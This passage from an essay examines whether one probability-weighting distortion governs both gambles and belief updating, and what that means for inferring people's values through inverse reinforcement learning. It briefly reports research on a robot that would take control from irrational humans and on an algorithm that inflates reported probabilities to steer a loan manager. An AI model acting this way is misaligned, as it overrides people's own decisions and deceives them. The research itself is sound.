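The noisier people's answers are, the more problems each person has to solve. Suppose someone's answers to the same problem vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 in log odds. Two priors, evidence in both directions and 10 repeats of each combination give 40 updates per person. The halfway metric makes the gap 1.15 wider at 90% than at 50%, and the experiment would measure this difference with a standard error of 0.32, which is small enough to distinguish one person with the halfway metric from a Bayesian.

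It's much harder to tell people with different metrics apart. If the true widening varies between people with a standard deviation of 0.3, noise would account for about half of the variation in the estimates. With 40 repeats, it would account for about a fifth.

The conjecture predicts a negative correlation between how much people stretch the ends of the scale in gambles and how much their gap widens. If the true correlation is −0.5 and half the variation in both measures is noise, the measured correlation will be about −0.24, and detecting it 80% of the time takes about 130 people. If only a fifth is noise, about 50 people are enough, but each has to solve four times as many problems. These figures are illustrative, but they show why the existing data aren't enough. In the main experiments of *Cognitive uncertainty*, each person initially valued six gambles or solved six updating problems.

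Those experiments suggest another reason for a wider gap. Enke and Graeber found that people are least sure of their answers at middling probabilities and surer near 0% and 100%. If people compress their answers less when they feel surer, the gap could widen at 90% without any metric. People who reported no uncertainty gave the evidence about 1.4 times as much weight as people who were 50% uncertain. The halfway metric predicts a factor of 1.8, so differences in certainty could account for a good part of the effect. Participants should rate their certainty after each answer, so that researchers can compare answers given with equal certainty.

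### Objections about very small probabilities

One reader of Hobson's post expects people to ignore the difference between one in a million and one in a trillion, both when weighing evidence and when making choices. The difference is enormous in log odds, so ignoring it when weighing evidence would be an extreme form of the error Hobson describes. Ignoring it when making choices would be the opposite of the error Hobson describes, because someone who treats a one-in-a-million chance as no better than one in a trillion gives it too little weight, while the halfway metric gives it about 640 times its proper weight.

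A defender can reply that the person's scale stops at some small probability. An experiment could look for the cutoff with less extreme numbers. Someone who values money in proportion to its amount and doesn't distort probabilities pays 10 times as much for a 1-in-1,000 chance of a prize as for a 1-in-10,000 chance. With the halfway metric, they pay about 3.2 times as much. If both chances fall below the cutoff, they pay the same for each. The same cutoff should then appear when they update their beliefs, so it shouldn't matter whether a claim starts at 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000.

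The same reader suggests that going from no chance to a 0.01% chance is a discrete step, from not keeping track of something to keeping track of it. This could explain why the first percentage point seems so important without stretching the scale. But a single step at zero wouldn't make the second percentage point special. With the halfway metric, going from 1% to 2% adds about four times as much weight as going from 46% to 47%. If the curve is a straight line with a jump at each end, both changes add the same weight.

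Enke and Graeber's simplest model implies such a straight line, but they note that people usually respond more strongly to probabilities near 0% or 100% than to those in the middle, so the jump is unlikely to be the whole explanation. If it were, we would have no reason, based on gambles, to expect larger updates at 90% than at 50%.

Another reader points out that extreme probabilities are uncertain. A fair coin is very unlikely to produce a long run of heads, but the coin might have two heads, or the observer might be hallucinating. A single tail then rules out several strange possibilities at once, so a large change of mind can be reasonable.

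Distrust could affect the experiment too. Suppose the experimenter says that the first bag has a prior of 1%, but a participant thinks there is a 5% chance that the experimenter is lying and the prior is really 50%. The participant's overall prior is then about 3.5%, and a blue ball should raise it to 6.7%. An agent with the halfway metric who trusts the experimenter would reach 7.3%, so the experimenter could easily mistake sensible distrust for a distorted metric.

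Researchers should therefore measure the prior before each draw and base their predictions on it. The measured prior depends on the method. In *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating*, participants earned the most by reporting the value they considered most likely, not their average belief. Under that rule, the distrustful participant would report 1%, and their reasonable answer of 6.7% would look like an overreaction. The comparison with a lottery should instead give 3.5%. It would also help to reduce the distrust, for example by letting participants inspect the bags or by having a randomly chosen participant roll the dice and announce the result, as Antoniou and colleagues did in each session.

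### Results that would refute the conjecture

The clearest refutation of the conjecture would come from people whose gambles show an inverse-S curve but whose gap, after correcting for reporting errors, is no wider at 90% than at 50%. The curve implies a wider gap at 90%, and changing k can't remove that difference. If most participants showed this pattern, the conjecture would be wrong as a general account of how people handle probabilities.

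The one-metric hypothesis would also fail if the gap widened but people's own gambles predicted their updates no better than a stranger's gambles did. People would then make similar errors in both tasks without having a personal metric that links the two. If a curve fitted separately to updates predicted new updates much better than the curve fitted to gambles did, people would need at least two metrics.

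General underreaction wouldn't refute the conjecture, because a small k would produce it. A positive correlation between the two errors would be only weak evidence against the conjecture, because carelessness or difficulty with numbers could make the same people worse at both tasks and hide the predicted negative correlation. A reliable negative correlation of about the predicted size would be the strongest evidence for it, because the rival explanations don't predict one.

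## What could an observer infer about a person's values?

If people do use a single metric, an observer could study someone's mistakes about evidence and use them to work out what the person wants. Behaviour alone doesn't reveal this, because it depends on two things that the observer can't see:

behaviour = decision procedure applied to values

A person's decision procedure is everything that leads from wanting something to acting on it, including any biases. An observer inferring someone's values therefore has to choose a set of values and a decision procedure that together produce the behaviour. Someone who loves gambling and judges the odds accurately would buy the $2 lottery ticket, but so would someone who only wants money and has a distorted sense of the odds.

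Computer scientists call it inverse reinforcement learning when a program infers a person's values from their behavior. According to *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017), such programs usually assume that people choose the best option, perhaps with some random errors. A person with an intermediate metric makes errors that aren't random, and the program will treat those errors as tastes.

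### One metric that looks like two attitudes to risk

Someone who has the halfway metric and values money in proportion to its amount gives a 10% chance a weight of 0.2048, so a 10% chance of $100 is worth $20.48 to them. A 90% chance of $100 is worth $79.52 to them.

An observer who doesn't suspect any distortion might assume expected utility, with a utility of x^r for an amount x. If r is above 1, the person likes risk, and if r is below 1, they dislike it. Each price then gives a value for r:

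r = ln(probability) / ln(price / 100)

The observer infers from the first price that r is 1.45, so the person seems to love risk. The second price gives an r of 0.46, so the same person seems to dislike risk strongly. The person prices a 50% chance at $50, which makes them look risk-neutral.

Neither estimate predicts the other price. Someone with an r of 1.45 would pay $93 for the 90% chance, and someone with an r of 0.46 would pay only 67 cents for the 10% chance. If the observer fits a single r to both prices by least squares, the estimate is about 1.3. That describes someone who is mildly risk-seeking in both gambles, which this person isn't, and seeing the same two prices a thousand more times wouldn't change the estimate.

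The halfway metric explains both prices with r equal to 1. In fact, the observer only has to know that the metric is symmetric. The weights of 10% and 90% then add up to 1, so the correct r must satisfy

0.2048^r + 0.7952^r = 1

and only r = 1 does. But many people have lopsided curves, and without symmetry these prices fit any r at all. For example, r could be 2 if the weights were 0.042 and 0.632. An observer of everyday life rarely sees enough gambles with different prizes to separate weights from utilities, as Gonzalez and Wu did.

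### Borrowing the distortion from belief tasks

A shared metric would be most useful for inferring a person's values. A problem about bags of coloured balls has a correct answer, which follows from Bayes' rule whatever the person's tastes. The correct price for a gamble depends on how much the person wants the prize, which the observer is trying to find out. If the same metric governs both tasks, the observer can measure it on the ball problem and then apply it to the gamble, where the correct price is unknown.

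*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats behaviour as the product of a person's rewards, their beliefs about what their actions lead to, and how much they care about the future. Even complete knowledge of the behaviour doesn't determine all three, but the beliefs are easier to identify when the observer can treat the reward as known. One example is a tennis server, whose reward is 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, though identifying the server's beliefs also requires some reasonable restrictions on their form. An experimenter who pays people for accurate answers creates a similar situation.

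Suppose the observer finds that a person's reaction to weak evidence, relative to Bayes' rule, is 1.67 times as strong at a prior of 10% as at 50%. In the family of metrics used here, this means that a = 1/2, so a 10% chance has a weight of 0.205. The observer can then infer from a single price of $20.48 that r is 1. Without the belief task, a could be anywhere from 0 to 0.9, and the same price would fit any r from 1.45 down to 0.57. Even an imperfect estimate of a helps, since an estimate of 0.4 would give an r of 1.10 and an estimate of 0.6 would give 0.90.

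An observer could also use belief tasks to distinguish a distorted metric from a fear of disappointment, which they can't do from gambles alone, however many they see.

All of this depends on the hypothesis being true. Suppose the person has undistorted weights when gambling and prices the two chances at $10 and $90. Suppose also that an observer assumes a = 1/2, either because of how the person updated beliefs or because most people seem to have a metric like that.

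| Weights the person uses | Weights the observer assumes | r inferred at 10% | r inferred at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway metric | Undistorted | 1.45 | 0.46 |
| Halfway metric | Halfway metric | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Undistorted | Halfway metric | 0.69 | 2.18 |

The errors in the last row are the reciprocals of those in the first. The observer now thinks that a perfectly neutral person avoids long shots and loves to risk a nearly certain prize. An unnecessary correction therefore does as much damage as a missing one, in the opposite direction. (Experiments with learning algorithms, which the next section describes, measure how costly such mistakes are.)

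An observer with only one price can't detect a wrong correction. With prices at two or more probabilities, a wrong correction makes the estimate of r change from one gamble to the next, so the observer should check for this before trusting the result. Zhang and colleagues found no reliable link between people's slopes for gambles and for dots, so a distortion measured in one task is at best a first guess at the distortion in another.

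### Why behaviour and simplicity aren't enough

Even unlimited observations would not, on their own, reveal a person's values. Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that the observer already knows the person's policy, meaning what the person would do in every possible situation. They show that any set of values is compatible with that policy, because there is always a decision procedure that ignores the values and produces the policy anyway.

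Scientists often face many theories that fit the data, and prefer the simplest one. This preference is called Occam's razor, and one can make it precise by measuring the length of the shortest computer program that produces each theory. Armstrong and Mindermann show that three absurd pairs do very well on this measure:

- The person wants nothing, and follows the policy regardless.
- The person wants only to do what the policy prescribes, and is perfectly rational.
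- The person wants only to avoid what the policy prescribes, and always picks the worst available option.

On the second of these, the gambler doesn't care about money and wants only to say "$20.48" when offered a 10% chance of $100.

The three absurd pairs are simple because each can be built from the simplest pair that fits. Running the simplest pair's program gives the policy, and a few more lines of code turn the policy into any of the three. So none of them can be more than a few lines longer than the simplest pair. We can also reverse a person's values by putting a minus sign in front of them and another in front of the decision procedure. The behaviour stays the same, and the program is hardly any longer. Simplicity therefore barely distinguishes someone who wants money from someone who hates it and is very bad at avoiding it.

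This part of the argument is solid, but the reasonable pair might be the simplest, in which case Occam's razor would favour it. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that this is unlikely, because a description of the reasonable pair has to give the exact size of every bias and explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. A good objection is that human behaviour is also very complicated, so a long description of values and biases might still be the shortest way to generate it. We could also split the history of the universe into absurd pairs, for example by saying that the only law of nature is that everything happens exactly as it did, but few people conclude that simplicity is useless in physics.

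The comparison with physics is limited, though, because physicists can test a proposed law on new events. New observations of the person can't distinguish these pairs, since they all give the same predictions. The pairs differ only in which parts of the behaviour the person would want to keep.

### Would a single shared bias help?

A single metric would make the reasonable pair simpler, because the observer could describe errors about gambles and errors about evidence with one number instead of two. Stating a number to three digits takes about 10 bits, so leaving one out shortens the description only slightly compared with everything else that a description of a person has to include.

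Even a large saving wouldn't solve the problem. If the shared metric made the reasonable pair the simplest of all, the absurd pairs would be only a few lines longer, because the limit on their length holds relative to every pair that fits. A difference that small can disappear when the programs are written in another language. The reversed pair also gets the full saving, since a person who hates money and chooses badly can have the halfway metric too.

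The observer needs assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as rational. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and observation can't supply them. A shared metric would make one such assumption more attractive, namely that an error in a task with a known answer is also an error when it appears in a choice.

But even the belief task relies on an assumption of this kind, because Bayes' rule gives the right answer only for someone who wants to be right. Armstrong (2021), in *Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information*, gives an example of how easily an assumption about what someone wants can be wrong. A person bids for chocolate in an auction where the best strategy is to bid one's true valuation. Before each sale, the announcer mentions a random number, and the bid moves towards it. The person may have a bias, or may be rational and enjoy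 naming prices close to numbers they have just heard. The announcer also calls milk chocolate "sweet" and dark chocolate "sour". If those words affect the bids, someone who bids more for milk chocolate may prefer dark. Armstrong combines such possibilities into six pairs of biases and preferences that all lead to the same bids.

Another experiment wouldn't settle which explanation is right, because one can always add another odd desire that explains the new result. For example, if the bidder could choose the random number, someone who enjoyed matching it would pick a low one to get the satisfaction cheaply. If the bidder picked a high one instead, one could suppose some other desire. We reject such explanations because we already assume that people want money and don't care about random numbers. Armstrong thinks these assumptions are true, but a program wouldn't learn them just by watching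 people.

The same goes for someone who moves from 1% to 7.3% on weak evidence. If they are paid for accuracy, it is far-fetched to suppose that they moved so far because they like giving dramatic answers. The observer therefore needs only a weak assumption, certainly weaker than assuming that we know how much the person ought to pay for a gamble.

An observer could also look at how the person makes the decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who has a very strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be trying to seduce him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he will win. These opposite goals lead to the same action. If we could read her decision procedure, we could tell which goal she has, because the procedure uses the cards in the first case and Bob's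 behaviour in the second.

The single-metric hypothesis is a claim about what happens inside people, so evidence about their internal processes could support it directly. For instance, brain recordings might show that the same signal tracks probability both when people gamble and when they update their beliefs. Researchers would still have to establish that the signal represents probability rather than something that accompanies it, such as excitement about the prize.

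### Is it a mistake or a preference?

Suppose the observer has somehow established that the person has the halfway metric. This person would pay $6.38 to remove a 1% risk of losing $100, although the risk costs only $1 on average. It still isn't obvious whether someone who manages the person's insurance should buy a policy against this risk for $4.

The argument for correcting the person is that they misjudge the risk. They don't think losing $100 is more than 100 times as bad as losing $1, but the risk feels bigger to them than it is. As a result, 100 people like this would together pay $638 to avoid losses that average $100 in total. If Oprea's participants understood his riskless gambles, their choices also suggest that part of the distortion is a mistake.

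The person's choices also conflict with each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the most widely discussed objection to theories that depart from expected utility is that people who follow them may fail to carry out their own plans. Suppose our person has a 25% chance of reaching a second stage, where they can take $3,000 or an 80% chance of $4,000. In advance, the plan to gamble gives them a 20% chance of $4,000, which they value at about $1,181. The plan to take the $3,000 gives them a 25% chance of $3,000, which they value at $1,000, so they plan to gamble. Once they reach the second stage, the gamble is worth only about $2,819 to them, so they take the $3,000. They would pay up to $181 in advance to commit themselves to gambling, and up to another $181 later to get out of it.

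*Rational risk‐aversion* (2024) adds the objection that someone who is indifferent between two options should also be indifferent to letting a coin choose between them. Our person is indifferent between $20.48 and a 10% chance of $100, but values a coin toss between them at $22.31, so they would pay up to $1.83 to let the coin choose.

The best argument for respecting the $6.38 comes from the philosopher Lara Buchak, who asks whether people who violate expected utility may still be pursuing their ends in a rationally permissible way. She thinks that they may. Even after someone has decided how much they want each outcome and how probable it is, they still have to decide how much the worse possibilities should count against the better ones. Her theory, risk-weighted expected utility, starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight that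 depends on the probability of doing at least that well. For the risk of losing $100, this gives

−100 + w(0.99) × 100 = −6.38

The weighting function w, which Buchak calls the risk function, must run from 0 to 1 and never decrease. The halfway metric's w meets these conditions, so the formula fits two people equally well: one who feels that a 1% chance is larger than it is, and one who judges it correctly but gives extra weight to the worst case.

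Without some such function, the observer has to explain the $6.38 by the person's utility for money, which leads to absurd conclusions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a result by the economist Matthew Rabin. Under expected utility, anyone who would turn down a coin toss between losing $100 and winning $110 at every level of wealth must also turn down a coin toss between losing $1,000 and winning any amount. Our example leads to an even more extreme conclusion. If the person would pay $6.38 at every level of wealth, and their utility has the exponential form that makes this possible, they must refuse to risk $23 on a coin toss even for a prize of a billion dollars.

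Buchak's defence works better for the insurance than for the rest of this person's behaviour. In her theory, a risk-avoidant person has a weighting curve that never rises above p, so they will pay more than $1 for the insurance but at most $10 for a 10% chance of $100. Our person pays $20.48. Her formula allows this, but "I care more about the worst case" doesn't explain it, so the person would need another reason for liking long shots. It is also unclear whether one risk function should apply to all of a person's choices, a question Armendt discusses in *On Risk and Rationality*. A person might reasonably be more cautious about their health than about their savings.

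The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Buchak's *Risk and Rationality* lists three responses to the Allais paradox. One can reject expected utility, as Buchak does; call the preferences irrational; or describe the outcomes differently. On the last approach, losing $100 after turning down insurance is worse than losing $100 otherwise, because the person will regret turning it down. For the person to pay $6.38 for the insurance, the regret would have to be as bad as losing another $538. This is hard to believe, but an observer could test it by asking what the person would pay if they would never find out what the insurance had saved them from. With enough new descriptions, however, every choice becomes rational, just as it does if we suppose that a person's only wish is to do whatever they do.

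An observer who can't decide between these views doesn't have to pick one. If the $6.38 is a mistake, buying the policy at $4 wastes $3. If it is a preference, refusing the policy costs the person $2.38 by their own standards. Counting a dollar equally in both cases, the observer should pay at most

$1 + $5.38 × (probability that it is a preference)

At even odds, this is $3.69, so the observer should turn down the policy at $4. But the calculation leaves out the value of letting people decide for themselves. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a robot that best served people's preferences would take control away from irrational humans, which is a reason to be cautious about calling anyone irrational.

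### What people say on reflection

Another way to distinguish mistakes from preferences is to show people their choices and ask whether they want to change them. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, did this with six rules of rational choice. Participants first said whether they wanted each rule to make a choice for them, and about 85% did. Only about 10% wanted control rules that said the opposite, so they weren't agreeing with everything. They then chose between lotteries with prizes of up to $30, and often broke the rules, whether or not they had endorsed them.

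When participants saw that a choice conflicted with a rule they had endorsed, they changed the choice to fit the rule in 47% of cases and gave up the rule in 13%. In just over a third of cases, they kept both. Counting only the first two responses, participants treated the choice as the mistake about 78% of the time.

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, found almost the reverse. About 70% of the violations they could classify clearly were intentional. They left out the absurd control rules, which may have made the sensible ones look better by contrast. They also let everyone revise their answers, including people who had never endorsed the rule, while Nielsen and Rehbeck followed up only on people who had. And many of their participants saw the lotteries side by side in a table, which makes it easy to see when they might regret a choice.

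Most of these results give little evidence about a distorted metric. Herweg and colleagues tested four rules, and a person with the halfway metric obeys three of them. They never prefer a plainly worse lottery, never prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and never treat two descriptions of the same odds differently. They break only branch independence, which says that if two lotteries share an outcome with the same probability, replacing that outcome in both shouldn't change the preference between them. The Allais pattern breaks the same rule. In this experiment, violations of branch independence were more often intentional than mistaken, but either regret or a distorted metric could produce them.

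For the insurance, an observer could tell the person that if 100 people each bought the policy at $6.38, they would pay $638 in total, and that on average one of them would have lost $100. A person who then lowers their price was probably misjudging the risk, and one who keeps it may simply be cautious. (The observer should describe 100 people rather than one person buying 100 policies, because losses average out over many policies and a cautious person could sensibly pay less for each.) But the observer would still have to decide how much the revised answer counts. Armstrong and Mindermann mention that when Slovic and Tversky argued with people about the Allais paradox in 1974, some changed their minds about what was rational. Whether the answer after an argument is more authentic than the one before it is a normative question. Nielsen and Rehbeck favour the later answer, because people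 then know more about what their choices imply.

If people do have a single metric, an observer could also test whether a person's choice about insurance reflects a real preference without trying to persuade them. The observer could have them practice with bags of balls, starting from extreme priors, until they updated more accurately, and then ask about the insurance again. This practice should not change a real preference about insurance. But someone with only one metric can get better at weighing evidence only by moving that metric closer to log odds, which makes their gambling worse. If practice moved a from 0.5 to 0.75, the price they would pay to remove the 1% risk would rise from $6.38 to about $17.

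## How much do errors in the model of bias damage learned values?

The usual model of human choice in inverse reinforcement learning is Boltzmann rationality, which says that people may choose any option but choose better ones exponentially more often:

probability of choosing an option ∝ e^(β × value of the option)

Choices are completely random if β is 0 and get closer to perfect as β grows. If β is 0.2 per dollar, someone choosing between two options picks the one worth $5 more about 73% of the time.

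This model allows for random mistakes but not systematic ones. Someone who has the halfway metric and values money in proportion to its amount treats a 10% chance of $100 as worth $20.48, so with the same β they choose it over a sure $15 about 75% of the time. Boltzmann-rational people choose the worse of two options less than half the time, so an observer who assumes undistorted probabilities can't explain this as noise and has to conclude that the person values $100 more than ten times as much as $15.

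Developers make a similar assumption when they tune language models on people's choices between pairs of answers. A distorted metric matters there only if a rater has to weigh a risk, for example, when judging advice about a drug with a 1% chance of a serious side effect.

### A doctor with a threshold

Risky decisions can reveal more about someone's values than easy ones. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) shows this for inverse decision theory, in which an observer infers someone's values from their yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty. In the paper's main example, a doctor decides whether to treat patients for a heart attack. Treating someone who isn't having one incurs a loss of c, a number between 0 and 1, and failing to treat someone who is incurs a loss of 1 − c. A doctor who minimises expected loss treats a patient if the probability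 of a heart attack is at least c, so an observer who knows the probabilities can estimate c by looking for the probability at which the doctor starts treating patients.

Decisions with an obvious answer don't help. Nobody would quarantine a traveller who has a perfectly accurate negative test, however they weigh freedom against public health. If the traveller has symptoms and no test result, the decision depends on that tradeoff. Laidlaw and Russell prove that without uncertainty no algorithm can learn c. With uncertainty, an observer can find c to within ε, with probability 1 − δ, after

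ln(2/δ) / (dε)

decisions, where d is roughly the density of cases near the threshold. If patients' probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, then 74 decisions are enough to find c to within 0.05 with 95% confidence.

The doctor may have flaws, such as looking only at blood pressure and heart rate. If the observer knows which information the doctor ignores, much the same formula applies. Otherwise, the number of decisions the observer needs can grow with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. But Laidlaw and Russell assume expected utility throughout and leave prospect theory to future work.

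A distorted metric could make the inferred values badly wrong. Suppose a patient has a 1% prior probability of a heart attack, and a symptom with a likelihood ratio of 2 raises this to 2.0%. If the doctor decides to treat, an observer who assumes no bias will conclude that the doctor considers a missed heart attack at least 49.5 times as bad as a needless treatment. The table shows what the observer should conclude if the doctor uses the halfway metric.

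| Where the doctor uses the halfway metric | Weight on a heart attack | A missed attack is at least this many times as bad |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 2.0% | 49.5 |
| Only for weighing evidence | 7.3% | 12.7 |
| Only for weighing outcomes | 9.0% | 10.1 |
| For both | 17.4% | 4.7 |

If the single-metric hypothesis is right, the two errors compound when a condition is rare and the evidence points towards it. An observer who corrects for only one will still overstate the doctor's fear of missing an attack by a factor of two or more.

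Observing more decisions won't necessarily reveal the problem. A doctor who judges evidence correctly but weighs outcomes with the halfway metric still has a sharp threshold for treatment, but it is in the wrong place. If this doctor considers a missed attack 9 times as bad as a needless treatment, they will treat anyone whose risk is above 2.4%. An undistorted doctor who considers it 40 times as bad would use the same threshold.

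Laidlaw and Russell also propose a test for discrimination that compares a doctor's thresholds for different groups, such as patients with and without insurance. Distorted weights alone wouldn't bias this comparison, because they would move both thresholds equally, but distorted updating could. Under the halfway metric, a doctor who starts with different priors for two patients can end up with very different probabilities for them, even if the correct probability is the same, and so might treat only one. If a disease is more common in one group than in another, the doctor could seem to care less about one group while valuing everyone equally.

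### Do small errors stay small?

Some errors in the model are harmless, and *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) works out which ones, assuming that the algorithm has unlimited data. It uses two standards to judge the learned reward, which is the number the algorithm assigns to each outcome. Under the looser standard, the course of action that is best according to the learned reward must also be best according to the person's true reward. Under the stricter standard, the two rewards must rank every possible course of action in the same order.

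The Boltzmann model meets the looser standard for anyone who takes every action at least sometimes and the best one most often, whatever the pattern of their mistakes. It meets the stricter standard only if the person is Boltzmann-rational and the algorithm is wrong about β at most. A model that assumes perfect choice tolerates no error.

Someone with the halfway metric fails even the looser condition. If they can choose between a sure $5 and a 10% chance of $100, they usually gamble, which is the better choice by their own values. If the sure sum is $15, they still usually gamble, though the sure sum is now better. The same happens for every sure sum between $10 and $20.48.

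Skalse and Abate also prove that none of the standard models is robust to a mistake about the probabilities of an action's outcomes. A person with a symmetric metric plans as if these probabilities were different, at least when each action has only two possible outcomes, so the result applies to them too. But both standards require exact agreement. Skalse and Abate expect a nearly correct assumption to give a nearly correct reward, though they don't analyse this case. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (both 2024) continued this work.

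*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) examines what happens when the model of a person is only slightly wrong. It shows that a person's behaviour can be arbitrarily close to the model while the reward inferred from it is badly wrong. The example that shows this is contrived, because it changes the person's behaviour at exactly the actions that the algorithm happens to observe.

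The good news is a bound that holds under a further condition:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/s) × error in the model

The error in the model is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly the model predicts the person's actions in the situations they meet. The constant s is larger when behaviour depends more sharply on the reward. Because the left side is squared, cutting the model's error to a quarter halves the upper limit on the typical error in the reward.

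The condition, called log-concavity, roughly means that making an option more rewarding never makes a person switch away from it. A distorted metric can meet this condition, for example when the only unknown is the value of a single prize and the person's choices are otherwise Boltzmann-rational.

The bound shows that better models help, but it can be far too loose to show that a given model is good enough. For mistaken beliefs about probabilities, Hong and colleagues show that the model's error is at most a certain multiple of the error in the beliefs. With four actions, rewards of at most 1 and a discount factor of 0.9 (a reward one step later counts 90% as much), that multiple is 800. The halfway metric treats a 1% chance as 6.4%, which gives a limit of 86, but the model's error in such a task could never be that large.

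Their experiments are more reassuring. In small grid-shaped worlds, a simulated person underestimated the 30% chance of slipping in an unintended direction. The error in the inferred reward grew more slowly than the error in the model of the person. Hong and colleagues then had ten people play Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad, and trained a program to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The algorithm's estimate of where the players wanted to land steadily improved as the model of the player moved from near-perfect play towards this imitation.

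However, the algorithm had to learn only one number, the position of the landing pad. As the models improved, they also contained more of the behaviour they were meant to explain, and an observer wouldn't normally have such a good model in advance.

### When a known bias helps

An observer can sometimes learn more from a biased person than from a perfectly rational one. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found this in *Human irrationality*, using simulated people whose true rewards they knew. Most of the simulations used small random worlds with ten states and two actions, where each action could lead to either of two states. There were 64 possible rewards, and the algorithm inferring the reward saw up to 30 steps of behaviour at a time.

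One of their biases, the illusion of control, raises each probability to a power n and rescales the results to sum to 1. With two outcomes, this is Zhang and Maloney's curve with a slope of n and a crossover at 50%. (Their "prospect bias", despite its name, changes only the rewards and leaves probabilities alone.)

When the algorithm knew exactly which bias a person had, every bias except the prospect bias had at least one strength at which the algorithm learned more than it did from a perfectly rational person. For the illusion of control, the best strength was n = 0.1, which makes a 1% chance feel like 39%. That is an extreme distortion compared with Gonzalez and Wu's median slope of 0.44 for gambles.

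For example, suppose someone chooses between a sure $20 and a 1% chance of a prize, and we don't know whether the prize is worth $100 or $1,000 to them. An undistorted person refuses the gamble in both cases. A person with the halfway metric values the gamble at about $6 in the first case and $64 in the second, so their choice reveals how much they want the prize. If the sure sum is $5, the person with the halfway metric gambles in both cases, but the undistorted person gambles only if the prize is worth $1,000, so now only the undistorted person's choice reveals its value. A distortion therefore changes which choices are informative, but needn't make choices more informative overall. Chan and colleagues also picked the best strength of each bias before comparing it with rationality, so their result doesn't show that an ordinary amount of bias helps.

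In a simulated driving task, short-sightedness was the bias that made drivers' rewards easier to infer. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same under all four possible rewards, so the algorithm learned almost nothing. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and the algorithm gained about half of the information it needed to identify the reward.

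An observer benefits from a bias only if they know about it. When Chan and colleagues had the algorithm assume Boltzmann rationality for people with other biases, it could do worse than if it had ignored their behaviour. But in many cases, assuming the right kind of bias at the wrong strength was much better than assuming Boltzmann rationality. Mistaking one kind of short-sightedness for another was also better.

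This somewhat supports assuming a typical inverse-S curve for each person when their own curve is unknown, as long as most people have an inverse-S curve in that task.

### Learning the bias from data

An algorithm could try to learn a person's bias instead of assuming it. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested this on 8,000 examples of simulated people navigating 14-by-14 grids with seven rewarding or unpleasant squares. A neural network learned to imitate how a simulated person plans. The algorithm then looked for rewards that would make the network act as the person had.

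One version of the algorithm received the true rewards for 7,000 grids and had to infer them for the other 1,000. This is like measuring someone's distortion on problems about bags of balls before interpreting their gambles. Another version received no rewards. It started from the assumption that people choose perfectly and adjusted that assumption to fit the data.

The table shows how much of the available reward a perfect planner obtained when it used the learned rewards. An overconfident person overestimates the probability of a move's most likely result. The average covers twelve kinds of simulated people, half of them with random noise in their choices.

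| Method | Average | Overconfident | Overconfident and noisy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assuming perfect choice | 67% | 88% | 7% |
| Network, assuming Boltzmann rationality | 80% | 71% | 84% |
| Network, learning the bias from known rewards | 90% | 82% | 79% |
| Network, starting from perfect choice and adjusting | 86% | 87% | 86% |
| Exact planner, assuming near-perfect choice | 72% | 98% | 9% |

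Learning the bias worked better on average than either fixed assumption. But the network planned poorly, which lost more reward than learning the bias gained. For people who chose perfectly, the exact planner recovered 98% of the available reward, compared with 87% to 89% for the networks that learned.

Misjudged probabilities did little harm by themselves. The exact planner obtained 98% of the reward without allowing for overconfidence, but unexpected noise reduced this to 9%. Shah and colleagues suspect that assuming perfect choice works well because anyone who eventually reaches the best square reveals where it is, even if they take an odd route. In these grids, knowing the best square is nearly enough to obtain the reward. But someone deciding whether to buy a $4 insurance policy for another person needs to know how much that person dislikes the loss, and a distorted metric can change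 this estimate a lot without changing which outcome seems best.

The same experiment shows that a model can predict choices well without learning someone's values well. When Shah and colleagues removed the initial assumption of perfect choice and trained everything together, the algorithm correctly predicted 72% of a perfect chooser's moves in new grids, more than any other method. But planning with its learned rewards obtained only 3% of the available reward. The exact planner predicted just 26% of the moves but obtained 98% of the reward. (Grids often have several equally good moves, which lowers the accuracy of all the predictions.) This is possible because, as Armstrong and Mindermann argue, a flexible model of planning can reproduce behaviour with almost any reward. A model trained on a huge number of human choices could have the same problem.

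### Acting on an estimated distortion

An algorithm could also use someone's probability weighting curve to change the advice it gives them. *Decision-aid or Controller?* (Xu and Dean, 2023) describes a loan manager whose curve has a slope of 0.5 in log odds. If the algorithm reports an 80% chance that an applicant will repay, the manager acts as if it were 67%. To make the manager act on 80%, the algorithm has to report 94%.

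Xu and Dean show that, under fairly general assumptions, the algorithm can learn such a curve from the manager's responses to truthful advice. An error in the curve could be expensive. If a manager with no distortion is told that the chance of repayment is 94%, a 20% risk of default will look like a 6% risk. The method also depends on the manager not knowing about it. Once the manager responds strategically, the algorithm can communicate only a range that contains the right answer. These results are theoretical and concern one kind of decision at a time.

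Other researchers have used related models for different purposes. According to Hong and colleagues, Singh and colleagues (2018) took people's sensitivity to risk into account when learning rewards. In *Limited or Biased*, Liu, Dwarakanath and colleagues (2024) trained simulated investors with a bias based on prospect theory, to imitate human traders rather than to infer what they want. These investors made an artificial stock market easier to trade in but made its prices less accurate.

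### One distortion or one for each task?

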